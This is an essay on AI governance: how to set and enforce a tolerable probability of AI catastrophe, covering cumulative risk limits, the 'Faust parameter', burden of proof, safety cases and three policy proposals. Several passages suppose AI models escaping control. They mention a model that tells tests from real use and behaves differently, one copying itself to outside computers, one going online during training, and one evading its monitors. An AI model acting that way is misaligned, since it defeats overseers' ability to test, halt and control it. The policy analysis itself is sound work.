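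Thoma also thinks people will find it hard to keep to a limit on the total risk from a series of decisions, partly because they ignore risks they have already survived. After 20 releases at 0.058% each, the world programme has used about 1.1 of its 2 percentage points. A developer could then argue that everyone is still alive, that past dangers can't hurt anybody now, and that the full 2% is available again. This is correct as a forecast, but if every developer reasons this way, the limit never stops anyone. To prevent this, officials could fix a total for a period such as ten years and refuse to restore the part already used. They would then have to turn down some releases that look acceptable on a fresh calculation.

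The other reason is that thresholds are vague. Nobody can tell a total risk of 1.9% from one of 2.1%, so no single release clearly crosses the threshold. Provisions for trade-offs can make this worse. Most defenders of precaution accept some trade-off between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, and *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* argues that they then need either a threshold below which they ignore such risks or a clause that lets them overlook small differences. If the clause covers increases of 0.1 percentage points, it would allow each of 20 such increases in a row, which together add about 2 points.

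A release may also be the wrong thing to count, because a model can be dangerous before the public has it. Häggström notes that staff have to use a model to test it. If it is very good at manipulating people, testing already exposes them to that danger, so they would need to check for this ability before running the tests meant to detect it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* partly allows for this. It requires safeguards before deployment when a model reaches the capability level called High, and during development when a model reaches the next level, Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. A limit on the risk of AI catastrophe should therefore count training runs and use inside the company as well as releases.

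Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose a wide scope, given how they have handled climate change. The remaining option is to deploy AI and hope that an accident frightens people into banning the dangerous kind. A regulator who kept safety rules loose so that such an accident would happen would be using the victims merely as a means to protect others. A regulator who didn't intend an accident would be relying on luck, because the accident would have to be bad enough to bring about a ban without ending humanity.

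### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Aaronson defined someone's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. In February 2023, while working on safety at OpenAI, he wrote that his own "might be as high as 0.02". His main reasons were curiosity and wonder. He hoped later models might produce a quantum theory of gravity or explain why anything exists.

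A person's Faust parameter implies how much they value holding back. On the scale used earlier, where success is worth 100 and catastrophe 0, a person who is indifferent at a 2% risk values life without the answers at 98. That person comes close to meeting Rawls's gains condition, at least for knowledge. Bostrom's simplest model gave a risk limit of 97%, and so a value of only 3 for holding back, because success meant more than a thousand extra years of life. The same person could therefore have a Faust parameter of 2% for knowledge and a far higher one for medicine, so the figure means little unless the person says what benefit they would take the risk for.

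Häggström describes Aaronson as accepting a 2% risk because other dangers threaten humanity anyway and AI might save people from them. Aaronson did hope that AI would help with other crises, but the 2% was the risk he would accept in exchange for learning the answers. In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he also corrected readers who had taken the figure for an estimate of the danger. His own estimate of the chance that the AI race would play a central part in human extinction was also about 2%. He thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

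Aaronson's estimate was therefore about as high as the highest risk he would accept, so a little bad news could have reversed his conclusion. His view of policy did change after he read a draft of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone. He wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that he was less confident of disaster than they were but fully convinced that governments should be more cautious.

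Häggström accepts that there must be some tolerable level of risk, since no human activity is perfectly safe. He gives no figure of his own but puts the level far below the present danger, which he thinks is well into double-digit percentages. He says 2% may strike some people as shockingly large. With eight billion people alive, it amounts to 160 million expected deaths. His more important objection is to applying 2% separately to every new model. Using anyone's Faust parameter as a public limit is also a problem, because it describes a gamble that one person would take, and everyone else would be taking it too.

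### Limits in other hazardous fields

Regulators often set much lower limits. In *Why De Minimis?*, Adler (2007) describes the cut-offs that US agencies use for carcinogens, such as an added individual risk of one in a million. Aaronson's 2% is 20,000 times as high. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a cut-off usually marks a risk too small to worry about, while a Faust parameter is the highest risk someone would accept for an enormous prize. For risks between those two levels, people have to weigh the danger against the benefits.

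A cut-off for individual risk also doesn't account for whether humanity survives. If a chemical gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of fatal cancer, and their chances are independent, about 8,000 people will die. If an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, each person's risk and the average number of deaths are the same, but only the AI system could end humanity. Anyone who cares about that difference should set a stricter limit for the AI system than for the chemical.

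The closest precedent for a risk to everyone is the fear that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. Häggström compares the physicists' report, which ended by calling for further work, with OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without human help, and that fully describing such risks would take further research. The people in charge went ahead with both the nuclear test and the release of GPT-4.

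The parallel is weaker than it first appears. The physicists' report is dated 1946, after the test in July 1945, so nobody could have ignored its closing sentence when approving the test. Ignition also depended on fixed physical facts that scientists could calculate with increasing accuracy, whereas the facts about AI change with each new model. Häggström is still right that officials accepted a danger they had not ruled out. The wording he quotes also shows why a limit needs a number or a precise test. "Probably not" could mean 60% or 99.9%, so nobody can check it against a limit of 2%.

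### The burden of proof

Suppose the limit for the world programme is 2%, and the evidence supports only a range from 1% to 50%. Neither developers nor critics can then prove which side of the limit the risk is on, so development is stopped if the burden of proof is on developers and allowed if it is on critics. The same is true of any limit between 1% and 50%, so for now who bears the burden of proof matters more than whether the limit is 2% or 10%.

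Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and thinks they have failed to do so. Drug regulation works in a similar way, since the manufacturer has to show that a drug meets acceptable standards. The US Food and Drug Administration requires laboratory and human tests before it approves a drug, and monitoring continues afterwards because nobody can anticipate every effect.

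In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, the essayist Tomasik warns that placing a heavy burden of proof on either side can lead to extreme conclusions. He prefers to compare expected values symmetrically, and thinks this already justifies great caution about new technologies that could transform the world. An unequal burden is easiest to defend when one mistake is much worse than the other, as with extinction and a needless year's delay. The argument weakens as the delay grows. People who want a permanent ban should have to justify the much larger loss of benefits to everyone.

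A developer could not meet its burden of proof through ordinary testing, however many tests it ran. An engineer needs 149 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a product fails in fewer than 2% of trials. Confidence in a failure rate below the table's 0.058% requires about 5,200 such trials, and a rate below one in a million requires about three million. No one can run trials in which a failure would mean extinction, so developers have to use safer substitutes, and a model that can distinguish these tests from real use may behave differently in real use.

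They therefore need an argument about why the system is safe, as well as a record of passed tests. Engineers call such an argument a safety case. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes them as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains the most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

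*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, opposes extending this approach to general-purpose AI. The European Union's AI Act sorts applications by expected risk and requires the riskiest to go through testing and approval. The paper argues that regulators designed such frameworks for older systems that analyse large data sets, and that the frameworks suit models like ChatGPT and Claude badly because these work on different principles. It favours regulating specific applications case by case, and warns that the precautionary principle can distort priorities, protect established firms and stifle innovation.

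This is a reasonable argument about harms that depend on how people use a model. Bad medical advice and biased hiring need different rules, and the officials who already oversee medicine and employment may be best placed to write them. But a loss of control isn't specific to any one application. It could begin during training, before the model has any customers, when no regulator of applications would be responsible for it. A government could accept AEI's proposal for ordinary harms and still need a general rule for the few developers training the most powerful systems.

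### Who may accept the risk

Häggström rejects giving every person a veto over AI because the same rule would end much of the technological progress that has made people richer. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that if nobody has a veto, the arrangement should not be called "informed consent", because individuals cannot opt out.

Häggström wants collective consent instead, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks developers would need this even if they were certain to avoid a catastrophe, because success would disrupt every part of the labour market. He also cites polls in which Western majorities support slowing down. Those polls count against any claim that the public has agreed, but by his own standard they don't show that it has refused, since he doesn't think the electorate is well informed yet.

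In reply to complaints about consent, Aaronson says that nobody gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to introduce the printing press, electricity or cars. He asks what right anyone has to take generative AI away now that people have it. He adds that restricting a technology can itself be dangerous, citing the surveillance and mass imprisonment of the war on drugs. The reply works well for chatbots that people already use, but less well for systems that don't exist yet, because holding those back takes nothing away from anyone. Societies were also able to regulate cars after seeing the accidents.

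A vote could settle the tolerable level of risk as well as the general question. Suppose five voters would accept risks of 0%, 0.01%, 1%, 2% and 20%, and each prefers a limit closer to their own figure. In head-to-head votes, 1% beats every other limit. Two voters must then live with more risk than they would accept, though this imposes less on people than letting the fifth voter set the limit at 20%. A national election would also exclude most of the people at risk, because they live in other countries.

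International law might give those people some protection. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states already have a duty to regulate AI's threat to human existence. They argue that the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law, so states may not use scientific uncertainty to excuse inaction against a grave threat. They also cite the right to life in human rights law, which obliges states to actively protect people as well as to avoid killing them. They think the two principles together require governments to act even though nobody agrees on the probability of extinction.

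If this is right, campaigners can claim that a government is breaking the law without waiting for a new treaty. But the first step is open to dispute, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal content. A duty to regulate is also much less specific than a limit. One government might meet it by requiring safety reports and another by banning superintelligence, so a court would have to decide how much action was enough. Judges, instead of voters, would then have to decide what level of risk is tolerable.

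### Three proposals compared

Current proposals set the scope, the tolerable risk and the burden of proof very differently. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition until two conditions hold. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that would delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, its main parts include a slowdown that the United States and China could verify and much greater openness from AI companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets rules for one company at three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release.

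| Proposal | Scope | Threshold | Proof required | Condition for lifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence, whoever builds it | Development will be safe and controllable | Broad scientific consensus, plus strong public support | The same consensus and support |
| AI Futures Project | The major powers and their AI companies | No superintelligence before 2040 | Verification of the slowdown, with outsiders checking companies' work | The date, after years of slow development |
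| OpenAI | One company's models, from training to release | Risks "sufficiently minimized" at set levels of capability | Safety documents and, eventually, full safety cases | The company's leaders accept the evidence |

None of the three gives a maximum probability of catastrophe. This avoids false precision but leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides whether the threshold has been reached.

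A prohibition on superintelligence could fail without anyone openly breaking it. Developers could improve their systems in small steps and deny at each step that the result was vastly more capable than humans. Observers would then see AI outperform experts in one field after another while no developer sought the consensus that the statement requires. The prohibition could also become permanent by accident. AI safety leaders' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 ran from 5% to 95%, and people who disagree that much may never reach a consensus about any system. The condition for lifting the prohibition would no longer work if their disagreement stayed as wide after years of new research, or if opponents of a system couldn't name a result that would change their minds.

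Aaronson thinks something similar happened to nuclear power. In his account, activists treated any reactor cheap enough to compete as not yet safe enough and so kept raising its price, and the world burned more fossil fuels as a result. To avoid this, the people who write an AI safety standard could fix the pass mark before they see the results, and publicly explain any decision to raise it.

The AI Futures Project's plan has a clear end date, but this is also its main weakness, because the date will arrive whether or not anyone has solved the problems that superintelligence brings. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's six authors, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve those problems. Intermediate targets would give an early warning if progress was too slow. If safety researchers in the mid-2030s still couldn't predict how the next model would behave, governments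 would have a reason to extend the delay before it ran out. A longer delay also means longer exposure to dangers other than AI. At Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for those dangers, the 14 years from 2026 to 2040 carry a risk of about 1.4%, which is most of a 2% limit. Some of that risk might exist even without the delay, since superintelligence might not have arrived, or removed those dangers, at the start of the period.

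Verification is the other weak point. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check a company's safety work, but a secret project could also copy its methods. Inspectors would need to watch for unexplained stocks of advanced chips, unexplained electricity use, and any group outside the agreement whose systems suddenly matched those inside it.

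OpenAI's rules are the easiest to put into practice because OpenAI controls everything they cover. The Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that models are trained without an internet connection and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has got online. For research jobs, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These requirements are exact enough for an inspector to test, for example by ordering a halt and timing it.

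A fast halt does little good if nobody notices the problem or the model has already copied itself to a computer OpenAI doesn't control. The most informative measurement is therefore the time from the start of an incident to the order to stop. If investigators found that incidents had gone on unnoticed for days, the 35-second figure would be falsely reassuring.

The company also judges its own evidence. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it worked to "establish more evidence of alignment". This shows that a company will sometimes stop at real expense to itself.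 But "more evidence" is a weak condition for lifting a hold, because a single extra test would technically satisfy it. Outsiders should be suspicious if the company ends such a hold without publishing what it learned, if its leaders overrule the advisory group, or if it redefines a capability level just as a model reaches it.

Rules for one company also leave the worldwide risk uncontrolled, and OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone may fall behind its rivals. It has since proposed rules for several developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), each developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not said where the first threshold should be or what a developer must do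 to pass the check.

Among other tests, it suggests measuring perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Later training can give a model dangerous skills while barely improving its text prediction, so developers who relied mainly on this score could pass a threshold without noticing. Evaluators could check for this by comparing models with similar perplexity. If one were far better at hacking or evading its monitors, the score would be a poor guide to when developers should stop.
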